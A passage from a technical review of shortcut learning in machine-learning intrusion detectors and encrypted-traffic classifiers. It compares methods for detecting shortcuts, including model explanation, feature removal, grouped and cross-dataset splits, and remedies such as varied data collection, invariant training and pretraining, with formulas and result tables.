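The tree can be misleading, because Trustee compares it with the classifier only on the examples in the dataset. In the two-feature example, every example is (0, 0) or (1, 1), so a detector that uses only the tool's timing gives the same answers as one that uses only the mechanism, and Trustee cannot distinguish them. The tree may split on either feature, and its fidelity is 1 even if the classifier uses the other. The VPN tree also had perfect fidelity, yet altering the three bytes it used did not affect the network. Trustee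 also accepts data other than the training set, so a developer who can produce flows on which the features differ can avoid this problem.

### Explaining one prediction at a time

Local methods explain individual predictions instead of the whole model. LIME makes slightly altered copies of one input, records the classifier's answers and fits a simple model to them. SHAP divides a prediction among the features. It starts from a reference input, switches the features one by one to their actual values, and averages each feature's effect over every possible order. With two features, a detector $f$ that outputs 1 for an alarm, and a benign flow (0, 0) as the reference, the SHAP value of the first feature for an attack (1, 1) is

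$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[f(1,0) - f(0,0)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,[f(1,1) - f(0,1)].$$

The four rules from the two-feature example then have these values.

| Raise an alarm if | SHAP value of the mechanism | SHAP value of the tool's timing | Attack with new timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| the mechanism feature is 1 | 1 | 0 | detected |
| the timing feature is 1 | 0 | 1 | missed |
| both features are 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | missed |
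| either feature is 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | detected |

Unlike Trustee, SHAP distinguishes the two single-feature rules, because it queries the detector on flows of type (1, 0) and (0, 1). However, it gives identical values for the "both" and "either" rules, even though one misses every altered attack and the other catches them all. With real traffic, the mixed inputs may also be flows that no computer could produce, and a model's outputs for those may not mean much.

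Jacobs and colleagues object that local methods can mislead because their results depend on which predictions the analyst examines. The objection is weaker when the analyst examines many predictions together. Layeghy and Portmann (2022), in *On Generalisability of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, plotted SHAP values for whole test sets and found that one of their detectors amounted to a single threshold on the TTL.

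### A review of nine published models

In their 2025 editorial, Willinger and colleagues applied Trustee to published work. They looked for networking papers from 2017 to 2023 with F1 scores close to 1 and results they could reproduce, and found eight papers describing nine models. They called a model credible if it works in new settings and if people understand its decisions well enough to predict when it will fail. They judged none of the nine credible.

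The models range from intrusion detectors to a system that adjusts the quality of streamed video, and some of the papers have over a thousand citations. But the researchers describe their search as informal and ad hoc, so the fact that none of the nine models passed can't be used to estimate how common the problem is in the field. The researchers also built the tool and judged the models themselves. Since no model passed, the review does not show that their procedure would pass a sound one.

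Seven of the nine models come from the 2022 paper that introduced Trustee, and its claims about some of them are more tentative. The paper lists "potential" problems with new kinds of data for the operating-system classifier and the video system, and "likely" shortcut learning for a classifier of household devices. The VPN, Heartbleed and nPrintML results are much stronger evidence, because the researchers confirmed those failures with altered or new traffic.

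### Screening the features without a model

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, criticise methods like Trustee for depending on a particular classifier and a particular way of explaining it. Their own tool, BiasSeeker, examines only the data. It extracts the fields of every packet and scores each field $X$ by its adjusted mutual information with the label $Y$:

$$\text{AMI}(X,Y) = \frac{I(X;Y) - \mathbb{E}[I(X;Y)]}{\max\{H(X), H(Y)\} - \mathbb{E}[I(X;Y)]}.$$

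Here $I$ is the mutual information, or how much knowing the field reduces uncertainty about the label, and $H$ is the uncertainty itself. The expected value $\mathbb{E}[I]$ is what random shuffling would produce. It is included because a field with thousands of different values matches any set of labels to some extent by chance. The score is about 0 for an irrelevant field and 1 for one that corresponds exactly to the label. An expert then examines the highest-scoring fields and decides which have no plausible connection to the classes.

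This resembles the single-feature measure of Flood and colleagues and has the same ambiguity, because a good mechanism feature also scores high. A high score shows that a shortcut is available, but not that any model uses it.

A shortcut may not appear near the top of the list, although Wang and colleagues argue that it should because it must share information with the label. A field can share some information with the label and still rank low, and two fields can be uninformative separately but determine the label together. Suppose an artefact makes exactly one of two flags equal to 1 in every attack, while the flags are always equal in benign traffic, and all four combinations are equally common. Each flag alone has a score of about 0, yet a small decision tree that uses both classifies every flow correctly.

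### Changing feature values

If a detector depends on a feature, changing that feature should change its predictions. Flood and colleagues propose a visual version of this test called a fragility map. They demonstrate it on a random forest that detects password guessing against a website, with a near-perfect F1 on the ISCX 2012 dataset. The model's two most important features are the total bytes sent in each direction. They changed these features by increasing amounts, up to about half of their range, and plotted the F1 for each combination of changes as a coloured grid.

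The score was perfect with both totals unchanged and fell quickly as the changes grew. An attacker can alter both totals, for example by padding requests, and neither is a defining feature of password guessing. Flood and colleagues therefore conclude that the forest had learned a shortcut.

This test's main weakness is that features depend on one another. A flow with ten packets of at most 1,500 bytes cannot total more than 15,000 bytes. If a researcher sets the total to 40,000 and leaves the packet count at ten, the detector receives a flow that cannot exist, and its error is weak evidence of how it would treat real padded traffic. Jacobs and colleagues likewise argue that altered recordings should be realistic inputs that the model ought to handle. Repeating the attack with different settings, as they did for Heartbleed, avoids the problem but takes more work.

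A detector may still be using shortcuts even if the changes don't affect it, because each map covers only two features, and 80 features form 3,160 pairs. If several features carry the same artefact, changing any two may have no effect.

### Removing a field

A more drastic version of the test removes a field, either from the test data alone or from the training data as well. These two procedures measure different things, as Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed in *Shortcut in Generalization* with three models that identify the source or type of encrypted traffic. The models had been pre-trained on large amounts of unlabelled traffic. The researchers set the IP addresses to zero only in the test data, and then trained new versions of the models with the addresses set to zero throughout. The table gives the macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the individual classes.

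| Model | Addresses kept | Zeroed in testing only | Zeroed in training and testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| YaTC | 99.4% | 88.4% | 99.5% |
| NetMamba | 99.4% | 86.4% | 99.4% |
| ET-BERT (different dataset) | 82.4% | 4.3% | 35.3% |

YaTC lost 11 points and NetMamba lost 13 when the addresses were removed only from the test data, but both recovered essentially all of the loss after retraining without them. The addresses were therefore unnecessary for a high score on that dataset. A researcher who ran only the first half of the experiment might have concluded that the task could not be done as well without them.

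The two-feature example shows why dependence on a field does not prove that the task needs it. A detector that uses only the tool's timing misses every attack when someone sets the timing feature to zero. A detector trained without that feature learns the mechanism and makes no mistakes. Cherepanov and colleagues similarly found that their network relied heavily on ports and TCP counters but did not need them.

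Yu and colleagues attribute most of the 11- and 13-point losses to the models never having encountered zeroed addresses. That is possible, but the recovery does not establish it, because the timing-only detector would also recover completely even though it had depended entirely on the missing feature. Another result in the same study suggests that the models did use the addresses. When the researchers gave each flow substitute addresses instead of zeros, the losses were almost as large, at 10 and 11 points. Substitute addresses presumably look more like normal input than zeros do, so unfamiliar input is probably not the whole explanation.

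ET-BERT regained only some of the points it had lost and remained 47 points below its original score. Yu and colleagues say that the addresses may have carried information found nowhere else in the packets, or that pre-training may have left the model poorly suited to packets without addresses. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Removing a field can also give different results from ranking fields by importance. On ET-BERT's dataset, Yu and colleagues ranked 22 fields by four importance methods, each with three random seeds. The source address was among the top five in 92% of the rankings, and the destination address in 67%. They then removed one field at a time and retrained a simple linear classifier. Removing the source address lowered the score by 22 points, but removing the destination address did not lower it, probably because other fields carry the same information.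 An unchanged score after removal is therefore poor evidence that a model had not used the field. One shortcut may also have replaced another, as happened when Jacobs and colleagues repeatedly removed fields from nPrintML.

### Splitting by session, source or time

A grouped split puts all the data from the same connection, computer or recording in either the training set or the test set. If the model scores lower than it does with a random split, its random-split score had benefited from having the same groups in both sets.

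Yu and colleagues measured this benefit by varying the share of source addresses that appeared on both sides of the split. Going from no overlap to complete overlap raised ET-BERT's accuracy by 32 percentage points and a linear classifier's by 33. After they masked hardware addresses, IP addresses and ports, the same change raised accuracy by only about 8 points. Roughly three-quarters of the benefit therefore depended on fields that identify a computer or service. The remaining 8 points could come from subtler traces of the same computers.

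They also kept all flows started by the same computer on one side of the split. The table shows macro-F1 on two datasets. The first is the VPN dataset discussed earlier.

| Dataset and model | Flows split at random | No shared initiating computers |
|---|---|---|
| ISCXVPN, linear classifier | 50.2% | 18.9% |
| ISCXVPN, YaTC | 78.3% | 23.2% |
| ISCXVPN, NetMamba | 72.6% | 23.6% |
| USTC-TFC, linear classifier | 97.8% | 74.1% |
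| USTC-TFC, YaTC | 99.1% | 75.2% |
| USTC-TFC, NetMamba | 98.7% | 75.4% |

YaTC and NetMamba scored above 99% on the USTC-TFC dataset without IP addresses, but doing well without one identifying field did not mean that the models could recognise the same kinds of traffic from unfamiliar computers.

Some of the drop may come from less varied training data. If only a few computers produced a class, moving some of them to the test set leaves less variety in the training set, so even a model that ignores the computers' identities will do worse. On ISCXVPN, the pretrained models' lead over the linear classifier shrinks from more than 20 points to about 5, so a random split would also have exaggerated the value of the more complex design.

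A grouped split cannot reveal an artefact that every group shares. If all attackers run Linux and all ordinary users run Windows, the TTL predicts the label however the developer divides the computers. Roy and Minu kept each recording on one side of the split, and timestamps still raised their tree models' scores. Some classes cannot be divided because they come from a single group. CIC-IDS-2017 has one Heartbleed run from one machine, so no grouped split can put Heartbleed in both the training and test data.

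The result of a time-based split can depend on whether the data is divided within each class or across the whole recording. *The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable* (2026) compares three ways of dividing CSE-CIC-IDS2018, with the same features and the same three types of model. A random split gave a macro-F1 of about 0.8. Training on the earliest 60% of each class and testing on the rest gave almost the same result. Training on the earliest 60% of the whole recording gave about 0.02.

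The collapse occurred mainly because different attacks took place on different days. Seven attack classes were absent from the training data, so the classifier could not return their labels and scored zero on all seven. This is a limitation for anyone who needs to catch new attacks, but it is not evidence of a shortcut. The paper interprets the stable score under the class-by-class split as a sign that traffic within each class changed little over time. That is expected in a dataset where each attack was run with one tool in a short period. The later flows are near-copies of the earlier ones, so this split is too easy for much the same reason as a random split.

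### Testing on another network

A detector that has learned how attacks work should recognise them on a network that was not in its training data. Layeghy and Portmann tested this in 2022 with versions of four datasets that all have the same 43 flow features. They trained four classifiers and three anomaly detectors on each dataset and tested them on the other three datasets. All seven models were simple and used mostly default settings.

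The classifiers' F1 was on average 56 percentage points lower on the other datasets than on their own. The share of attacks differs enormously between datasets, so these scores should be compared with a baseline. If a share $p$ of flows are attacks, a detector that flags every flow has a recall of 1 and a precision of $p$, so its F1 is $2p/(1+p)$. The table compares this baseline with the best classifier results for each test dataset.

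| Test dataset | Share of attacks | F1 from flagging everything | Best F1, trained on the same dataset | Best F1, trained on another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoT-IoT | 99.6% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 94.8% |
| ToN-IoT | 64.0% | 78.0% | 94.0% | 85.5% |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 12.0% | 21.4% | 95.4% | 57.6% |
| UNSW-NB15 | 4.0% | 7.6% | 92.8% | 9.6% |

Layeghy and Portmann highlight a tree-based model as an exception to the general failure because it scored 94.8% when trained on UNSW-NB15 and tested on BoT-IoT. That is lower than the baseline score from flagging every flow. The same type of model scored 4.9% when trained on BoT-IoT and tested on UNSW-NB15, which is also below the baseline. No classifier trained on another dataset did much better than the baseline on UNSW-NB15.

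A shortcut can also transfer between datasets. The detector that scored 94.8% was the one whose SHAP values amounted to a single threshold on the TTL. The same research group made both datasets, so similar lab choices may have produced a similar artefact. A successful transfer is more convincing when different teams made the datasets with different equipment.

The anomaly detectors lost only 28 points on average, and Layeghy and Portmann conclude that they generalise better than the classifiers, but the comparison is weak. The anomaly detectors were tested on different samples, with equal numbers of attacks and benign flows, where flagging every flow as an attack gives an F1 of 66.7%. Two of the three detectors scored between 55% and 76% on the datasets they had trained on, so their scores had much less room to fall.

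Results from 2026 are no better. Besides the failures reported by Atif and Ali and by Hakim and colleagues, *The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable* describes a random forest trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 to detect distributed denial-of-service attacks. On both recording days of a later dataset, CIC-DDoS2019, it did slightly worse than chance and labelled nearly everything benign.

### How much of the drop comes from shortcuts?

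Performance can drop on another network for several reasons besides shortcuts, and the same random forest illustrates some of them. The researcher left the forest unchanged but readjusted its output probabilities using labelled flows from the start of each recording. With 1% of the second day's flows, the Matthews correlation coefficient (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) rose from slightly below 0 to 0.71. On the first day, it never exceeded 0.26, even with 10% of the flows.

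The forest had already ranked the second day's attacks above most of that day's benign flows, but its alarm threshold was set wrongly. Readjustment could not help much on the first day, because the ranking was barely better than chance. A developer who saw only the original scores would have thought the two failures equally bad. Calibration would not have distinguished the usable detector from the poor one either, because the readjusted probabilities were well calibrated on both days.

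Software can also cause a drop. Both datasets came from the same institute and the same flow-extraction program, but many column names differed. Matching the columns by name found only 24 shared features, while matching them by meaning found 45. Researchers who matched by name would have discarded almost half of the shared features and might have attributed the drop to the model. Datasets also use different definitions of an attack, especially for failed attempts.

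The traffic had also changed. By a common rule of thumb, 36 of the 45 features had shifted severely. Benign flows made up 38% of the relevant data in one dataset and 3% in the other, and the kinds of attack differed. A shift in a feature does not prove that the forest relied on it. The paper does not claim to have separated these causes, and Layeghy and Portmann did not separate them either. Their SHAP plots make shortcuts a plausible explanation for some of the failures, but do not show how many of the 56 points shortcuts account for.

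One useful check is to train a second detector on the new network. Classifiers trained and tested on UNSW-NB15 scored about 92%, so its flow features contain enough information to separate its attacks from its benign traffic. Missing information therefore doesn't explain why classifiers trained elsewhere failed on it. But the local classifiers may have relied on artefacts of the dataset, such as its telltale TTL values, so their score is not a fair target for a detector that has learned how attacks work.

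Tests give better evidence when fewer things change at once. The Hulk attack appears in two datasets from the same institute, but the initial window size identifies it in only one of them. This points to an artefact much more clearly than a general drop in F1 does. Flood and colleagues generated their own denial-of-service traffic with 60 combinations of web page size and network speed. A developer could train a detector on some combinations and test it on others, knowing exactly what had changed. Flood and colleagues did not report detection scores for such a test, only that their generated training and test flows overlapped much less than those in a random split of the original data.

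### Why a clean result does not clear a detector

Jacobs and colleagues point out that a single confirmed shortcut is enough to show that a model cannot be trusted, but failing to find one does not prove that the model is trustworthy. They consider proving that an arbitrary model is free of such faults an unsolved problem.

A researcher can demonstrate a shortcut with one change that leaves the attack working and makes the detector miss it, but ruling out shortcuts would require trying every change that an attacker or a new network might introduce. Changing one feature at a time is not enough, because the forest in the invented Heartbleed example still detected the attack when two of its six features were changed but missed it when five were. There are about 24 million ways to choose five features out of 80, and each feature could change by different amounts.

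A test that finds no failures still has some value if the developer states what was tested. If a detector catches all 300 attacks in a test where the timing of each was varied independently, the developer can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of attacks varied in the same way. This estimate does not apply to attacks on a different web page.

Mathematical proof can replace sampling for some properties. Flood wrote requirements for intrusion detectors as formal specifications and used verification software to check whether neural networks met them. Such a check can cover every input within the stated limits, including combinations nobody would think to try, but it only tests requirements that someone has written. A detector could still depend on the size of the victim's web page even if a proof showed that small changes in packet timing never hide an attack.

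## Ways to prevent shortcuts, and how well they work

More data from the same source cannot help a classifier distinguish a feature of how the attack works from a shortcut that always agrees with it. Developers can instead add attacks carried out in other ways, restrict the features, constrain the training, or start from a model trained on other traffic. Some of these remedies help only with underspecification, where several rules fit equally well, while others also help with structural failure, where the shortcut gets the best i.i.d. score.

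### Varying the attacks

The most direct remedy is to carry out each attack in many ways. Flood and colleagues did this for the web-flooding tool Hulk, recording 60 random combinations of web page size (1 to 10 megabytes) and attacker bandwidth (1 to 50 megabits per second). Their two measures of repetition fell to near the average for the comparison datasets from other fields.

| | Hulk in CIC-IDS-2017 | 60 combinations | Comparison datasets |
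|---|---|---|---|
| Average similarity | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Near-identical pairs in the most repetitive group | 98% | 62% | 45% |

The classifier can no longer identify this attack by a fixed response size, but it can still use any other pattern the tool produces that doesn't depend on page size or bandwidth.

Varying more settings doesn't have to take many more runs. Suppose an attack has five settings with two values each, and the team chooses all five at random for every run. After ten runs, the chance that at least one setting has had the same value every time is about 1%. But the team can only vary settings it has thought of.

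Benign traffic has to vary too. Flood and colleagues recommend that datasets include normal use of the service under attack, because otherwise a model may learn incidental details of how the attack traffic was made.

Varied data can fix both underspecification and structural failure, but structural failure requires more of it. In the two-feature example, one altered attack and one harmless flow with the tool's timing are enough to rule out everything except the mechanism. In the version where the shortcut is right for 99% of flows and the mechanism for 95%, a few exceptions still leave the shortcut more accurate. If a share $v$ of the flows has random timing, the shortcut is right for about half of those, so its overall accuracy is $0.99 - 0.49v$, which falls below 95% only when $v$ exceeds about 8%.

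Synthetic examples are a poor substitute for real ones. SMOTE, a common method for generating them, picks two similar examples $x_i$ and $x_j$ from a class and creates a new one between them, $x_i + \lambda(x_j - x_i)$, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. If both examples have the same value for a feature, so does the new one. When Flood and colleagues applied SMOTE to the Heartbleed flows in CIC-IDS-2017, the share with the same total for the attacker's packets fell from 72.7% to 71.4%.

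### Inspecting the model and collecting again

A team that doesn't know which settings matter can inspect the trained model to find out. *In Search of netUnicorn* (Beltiukov, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) proposes a loop of training a detector, inspecting the rule it learned, changing the data collection to break any shortcut, and retraining. Their platform, netUnicorn, makes it easy to collect new data. An experiment is a short program that assigns tasks such as "run this attack" to machines on different networks, and the two changes described below took about 10 and 20 lines of code.

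They tested the loop on password guessing against a web service. The training traffic came from a campus network with more than 40 small computers, and the test traffic from machines at three commercial cloud providers. They trained four models on flow features: a simple neural network, boosted trees, a random forest and TabNet, a neural network designed for tabular data.

All four models had an F1 of 1.0 on the first campus dataset but only 0.56 to 0.66 on the cloud traffic. Decision trees extracted with Trustee showed that the models relied almost entirely on the TTL. Nearly all the benign campus machines had the same TTL, so the models flagged benign cloud traffic that had a different one.

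For the second dataset, the team used a more varied mix of machines. Scores on the cloud traffic rose only slightly, and the extracted trees now split on the server's initial window size. For the third, the team made the attack tool open a new connection for every guess, and increased the amount and variety of benign traffic. All four models then scored at least 0.92 on the cloud traffic. The trees used packet-size statistics, which could plausibly distinguish repetitive login requests from ordinary use.

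Beltiukov and colleagues also tried cheaper alternatives at each stage. The table shows F1 on the cloud traffic.

| Training data | Neural network | Boosted trees | Random forest | TabNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First dataset | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| First, with twice as much data | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| First, without the TTL | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| Second dataset | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
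| Second, with twice as much data | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Second, without the window size | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| Third dataset | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Doubling the first dataset made every model slightly worse, and doubling the second helped a little. Dropping the suspect feature worked surprisingly well for the two neural networks. Without the third collection, they came within 0.06 of their final scores. Dropping the feature had no effect on the boosted trees and made the random forest worse on the second dataset, perhaps because these models learned another shortcut.

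While the cloud scores rose, the campus scores fell from 1.0 to between 0.88 and 0.97. A developer who judged the three datasets by i.i.d. scores would have kept the first.

The third collection changed both the attack and the benign traffic, so it isn't clear which change mattered. Beltiukov and colleagues also cited the poor cloud scores as evidence that the window size was a shortcut, so by the end the cloud traffic was no longer a fully independent test. They say they cannot guarantee that the final models are free of other biases.

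One remaining bias was that all the attacks came from a single program, Patator. When the team attacked with Hydra instead, F1 fell to between 0.81 and 0.87 because the models missed more attacks. Retraining on equal amounts of traffic from both programs raised F1 to between 0.91 and 0.96. The models can therefore learn to recognise Hydra, but testing whether they recognise password guessing in general would require a third program.

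The loop changes the data, so it can repair structural failure as well as underspecification if the inspection reveals the shortcut. People who have only a published dataset cannot use it.

A developer in that position may still be able to label some traffic from the network where the detector will run and train on it. Hakim and colleagues tried this with their four small detectors for industrial networks. They retrained a decision tree on its original data plus 14,805 labelled examples from one of the new networks, 25% of those available, and its F1 there rose from 0.17 to 0.64. With 10% of the available examples, it did not improve. They updated the three neural networks on the new examples alone. One peaked at 0.59 with 2,961 examples and fell to 0.43 with 14,805, one improved by less than 0.03, and one did not improve. Even the detectors that improved may have done so by learning the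 new network's own artefacts, since the evaluation examples came from the same network.

### Removing features

A detector can't rely on a shortcut feature it never receives. Removing the feature therefore works against structural failure as well as underspecification, as long as no other feature carries the same information. Addresses are the obvious candidates for removal, because an attacker's address on a test network doesn't help identify attacks on other networks.

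When it isn't obvious what to remove, someone has to decide. *ShortcutCatcher* (Zhao, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) automates this decision with a small labelled "verification" set recorded under different conditions from the training data.

1. It trains a model on the training data and ranks the features by importance.
2. It takes the five most important features and, for each one, retrains the model without it.
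3. It measures each retrained model's accuracy on the verification set, and permanently removes the feature whose absence gives the best result.
4. It repeats these steps until no features remain, then returns the model that did best on the verification set.

This procedure looks for features that the model uses heavily but whose removal would improve it, whereas ordinary feature selection discards features that the model doesn't use. With 80 features, the procedure needs about 400 retrainings, while trying every subset would take about $10^{24}$.

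Zhao and colleagues tested it on four traffic-classification tasks: recognising the type of service inside VPN traffic, recognising Android apps (two datasets) and recognising websites. The final scores come from a separate "check" set, which in one setting was recorded later on the same network. In the other setting, the researchers also simulated a new network by replacing the IP addresses and shifting the TCP timestamps. The table gives the macro-F1 of a random forest.

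| Task | Test data from the training period | Same network later: all features | Same network later: after removal | Simulated new network: all features | Simulated new network: after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPN services | 53.9% | 22.7% | 40.1% | 11.4% | 36.4% |
| Apps, a month apart | 66.5% | 54.7% | 58.9% | 17.3% | 26.5% |
| Apps, new versions | 70.5% | 58.7% | 58.9% | 16.6% | 28.5% |
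| Websites | 61.4% | 59.4% | 59.4% | 9.5% | 20.5% |

Removing features always improved scores on the simulated new network, and more than tripled the score for VPN services. The final scores were still far below those on the original test data, because the remaining features predict the label much less well. For the websites, removing features did not improve the score on the original network. IP addresses were good evidence on that network but became useless once they changed, so whether to remove them depends on where the classifier will run.

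These gains are partly circular, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, because the program identified addresses and timestamps as unreliable after the researchers had altered them. The program also detected an artefact that nobody had reported. In the app datasets, every packet in a flow had the same TCP checksum, so the checksum identified the flow. This number should differ from packet to packet, but the recording computers left the calculation to their network cards. The program detected the artefact only because the researchers had recalculated the checksums after changing the addresses, and it would have missed an artefact that their changes left intact.

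Results on a small verification set can also be misleading. The set for VPN services contained 60 flows, so an accuracy of 40% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, and the program repeatedly picks the best of five such estimates. The improvement on the check set is better evidence because that set wasn't used in the selection.

Removing a field also removes any legitimate evidence it carries. In one study, models without machine identifiers, ports and application details missed all DNS beaconing. Yu and colleagues masked hardware addresses, IP addresses and ports in the VPN dataset while keeping each flow entirely in the training or test data. The macro-F1 of a linear classifier fell from 68.4% to 60.1%. Some of that drop may have come from losing shortcuts and some from losing legitimate evidence, but the size of each part can't be determined from the score.

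Wang and colleagues object to removing every suspect field for this reason. They distinguish fields that reveal the label because of how the data was collected, fields whose absolute values identify a machine or session, and low-level fields that reflect the network environment. A field whose absolute value identifies a session may still be useful in relative form. For example, the counter that TCP uses to keep data in order starts at an arbitrary number in each connection. If it goes from 3,000,000,000 to 3,000,001,460, the starting number can identify the session, but the difference shows that the sender sent 1,460 bytes. Storing only the difference removes the identifier while still recording how much data was sent.

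### Grouping values into categories

Making a feature coarser, as a compromise between keeping and removing it, can fail to prevent shortcuts. This happened in the July 2026 study by Hakim and colleagues, whose industrial-network detectors received port categories instead of port numbers.

With exact port numbers, two of the four detectors did substantially better than the others on the training network. Grouping the ports into categories removed most of this difference, but the detectors then relied on the categories. Five categories accounted for 83% of total importance in the decision tree and 73% in one of the neural networks.

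The tree's top feature was the absence of a destination port. This was 96 times as common among attacks in the training network as among attacks in the first new network, and 435 times as common as in the second. Flagging everything as an attack would have given an F1 of about 0.19 on the first new network and 0.14 on the second. Only two of the four detectors clearly beat that baseline on the first, and none did on the second.

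Grouping ports removes a shortcut only when the ports involved fall in the same category. If all attacks go to port 8080 and all benign traffic goes to port 443, the two ports are in different categories and the shortcut remains. If the attacks go to port 22 instead, both ports are in the category below 1,024, so grouping removes the shortcut along with any legitimate information in the port. Unless someone chooses the categories with a particular shortcut in mind, grouping can help with underspecification or structural failure only by accident. Hakim and colleagues give cross-network scores only for grouped ports, so their results do not show whether exact port numbers would have been even worse.

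### Training several models that disagree

Changing the features requires a suspicion about which ones are at fault. The method that Teney and colleagues used to measure underspecification, training several models together and penalising them for relying on the same features, requires no such suspicion. The penalty for each pair of models is

$$\cos^2(\nabla f_1, \nabla f_2),$$

where $\nabla f$ is the input gradient, a list of how much the model's output changes with each feature. The penalty is 1 when two models respond to the features in the same proportions and 0 when their gradients are at right angles.

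For a linear detector, the gradient is the list of weights. In the two-feature example, ridge regularisation gives every copy equal weights on both features, so any two copies incur the full penalty. A pair with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) incurs no penalty. Both copies in that pair fit the training data, and one of them uses only the mechanism.

With many features, the penalty alone is too easy to satisfy. For example, two detectors could use different features that both reflect the same tool's timing. In Teney and colleagues' image experiments, models satisfied it by relying on different isolated pixels, so they added a second penalty that keeps each gradient close to the directions in which real images vary, estimated from unlabelled images.

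One test of the method used collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a vehicle. All four pictures matched the label in training, but only one did in each of the four test sets.

| Picture that predicts the label | Ordinary training | Best of eight varied models | Training on the test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 100% | 100% | 100% |
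| House number | 50% | 91% | 92% |
| Clothing | 50% | 81% | 81% |
| Vehicle | 50% | 67% | 69% |

Models trained the ordinary way relied only on the digit, the easiest picture to classify. For each picture, one of the eight varied models did almost as well as a model trained under the test conditions. These figures include a final stage of training without the penalties. However, the unlabelled images included collages whose pictures pointed to different labels, and a developer who has only single-signature traffic has no such examples.

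This method also requires choosing among the models, and the training data can't be used for that because all the models fit it. The middle column reports the best model on each test set, which Teney and colleagues identified using the test labels. On Camelyon17, the tumour-detection data from several hospitals, the best of 12 models reached 82% accuracy on a new hospital, compared with 68% for ordinary training. However, accuracy on the original hospitals did not predict which model would do best on the new one, and the best model for one new hospital was typically not the best for another.

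Choosing a model may not require much data. The models' accuracy on fewer than 1,000 labelled images from the new hospital had a correlation of 0.999 with their accuracy on the rest of that hospital's images. For an intrusion detector, the equivalent would be to repeat the attack with another tool and keep the model that still detects it.

This approach targets underspecification. It helps with structural failure only if the developer will keep a model with a lower i.i.d. score, because a detector based on the 95% mechanism scores lower on the original data than one based on the 99% shortcut.

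### Looking for rules that hold in every environment

With labelled data from several networks, training can favour features whose link to the label is the same in all of them. The best-known method is invariant risk minimisation. As *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) describes it, training looks for a way $\Phi$ of extracting features and a single classifier $w$ that is optimal in every environment $e$:

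$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_e R_e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{w'} R_e(w' \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e.$$

Suppose the mechanism feature is right for 95% of flows on each of two networks, while the shortcut is right for 99% on one and 97% on the other. Ordinary training on the combined data favours the shortcut, which is right for 98% overall. But if the classifier outputs probabilities and half of the flows are attacks, the best output for a flow with the shortcut is 0.99 on one network and 0.97 on the other. No single classifier based on the shortcut is optimal on both, so the invariance constraint excludes such classifiers. The best output for a flow with the mechanism is 0.95 on both networks, so the constraint allows a classifier based on the mechanism. In principle, invariance can therefore fix structural failure as well as underspecification.

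The constraint fails if the shortcut is equally reliable on every training network. If two laboratories both ran Patator at its default settings, the constraint would not exclude the tool's habits, because they would be as consistent across the two networks as the mechanism. The constraint can also exclude the mechanism itself. If one network is busier and loses more packets, the mechanism might predict the correct label for 85% of flows there and 95% on the other network. Dividing CIC-IDS-2017 by day would not provide suitable environments, because its makers ran each kind of attack on only one day.

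*Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) notes that theoretical and experimental work has found that the method generalises badly to new environments.

Results for a related method in intrusion detection may have come from the dataset. The method trains a network to represent traffic flows so that a second network cannot predict which of two datasets they came from. Its developers used two parts of UNSW-NB15, one with eight attack classes and the other with a ninth that had only 100 training examples. When Flood and colleagues repeated the experiment, the method's accuracy was 88%, compared with 82% for an ordinary neural network. After they removed flows that appeared in more than one attack class, along with suspiciously predictive features such as the TTL, the method's accuracy fell to 83.5%, and an ordinary network trained for longer reached 84.4%.

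### Pretraining on other traffic

Pre-training a model on large amounts of unlabelled traffic might let it learn features that it could not learn from a small labelled dataset. Pre-trained models did very well on early benchmarks, but much of that success came from relying on identifiers. *ProtoTab* (2026) reports that controlling for identifiers and leakage lowers the accuracy of representative traffic classifiers by more than 20 percentage points.

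*Understanding Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Encrypted Traffic* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) measured how hiding addresses and ports affected pre-trained models on a task with 120 websites. ET-BERT's macro-F1 was 60% with them hidden and 85% with them visible, and YaTC's was 74% and 93%. Pretraining did not stop either model from using these identifiers when they were available, so it does not protect against structural failure.

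ET-BERT's pretraining task also has a shortcut. The model learns by filling in hidden parts of packets, which it reads as overlapping pairs of bytes. For example, the bytes a, b, c and d become the pairs ab, bc and cd. If bc is hidden, the model can copy b from ab and c from cd without learning anything about traffic. Liu and colleagues built a version that reads one byte at a time and kept the rest of the design and the training schedule the same. With identifiers hidden, its macro-F1 on the website task was 86%, compared with ET-BERT's 60%.

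AlignTraffic, a network traffic classifier, combines two kinds of pretraining. It beat simple classifiers without pretraining by 6 to 31 percentage points on four public tasks. These tests hid identifiers and kept each flow entirely in either the training or the test data. Earlier studies had found that simple classifiers could match pretrained ones under such controls, so this is good evidence that pretraining can help. The lead might shrink under a stricter split, as it did when Yu and colleagues kept all flows started by the same computer in either the training or the test data.

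The researchers tested which parts of the packets AlignTraffic used by scrambling them and retesting the model on the website task. Scrambling the contents of the first packet reduced accuracy from 90% to 61%, while scrambling the other four reduced it only to 89%. The first packet contains part of the unencrypted exchange that sets up a secure connection, which can reveal details of the server. These details are legitimate evidence for recognising a website, but they could stop working if the site's operator changed the server's settings. The model did less well on some traffic from Tor, a network that hides what its users are doing.

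In *NetVAD*, Fürst, Levi and Steindl (2026) combined a pre-trained traffic model with an anomaly detector for intrusion detection. They trained the detector only on benign flows, so it could not learn the signature of a particular attack tool. They also removed addresses, ports, timestamps and packet contents. On the ToN-IoT dataset, the detector had an F1 of 0.98 and raised false alarms on 5% of benign flows.

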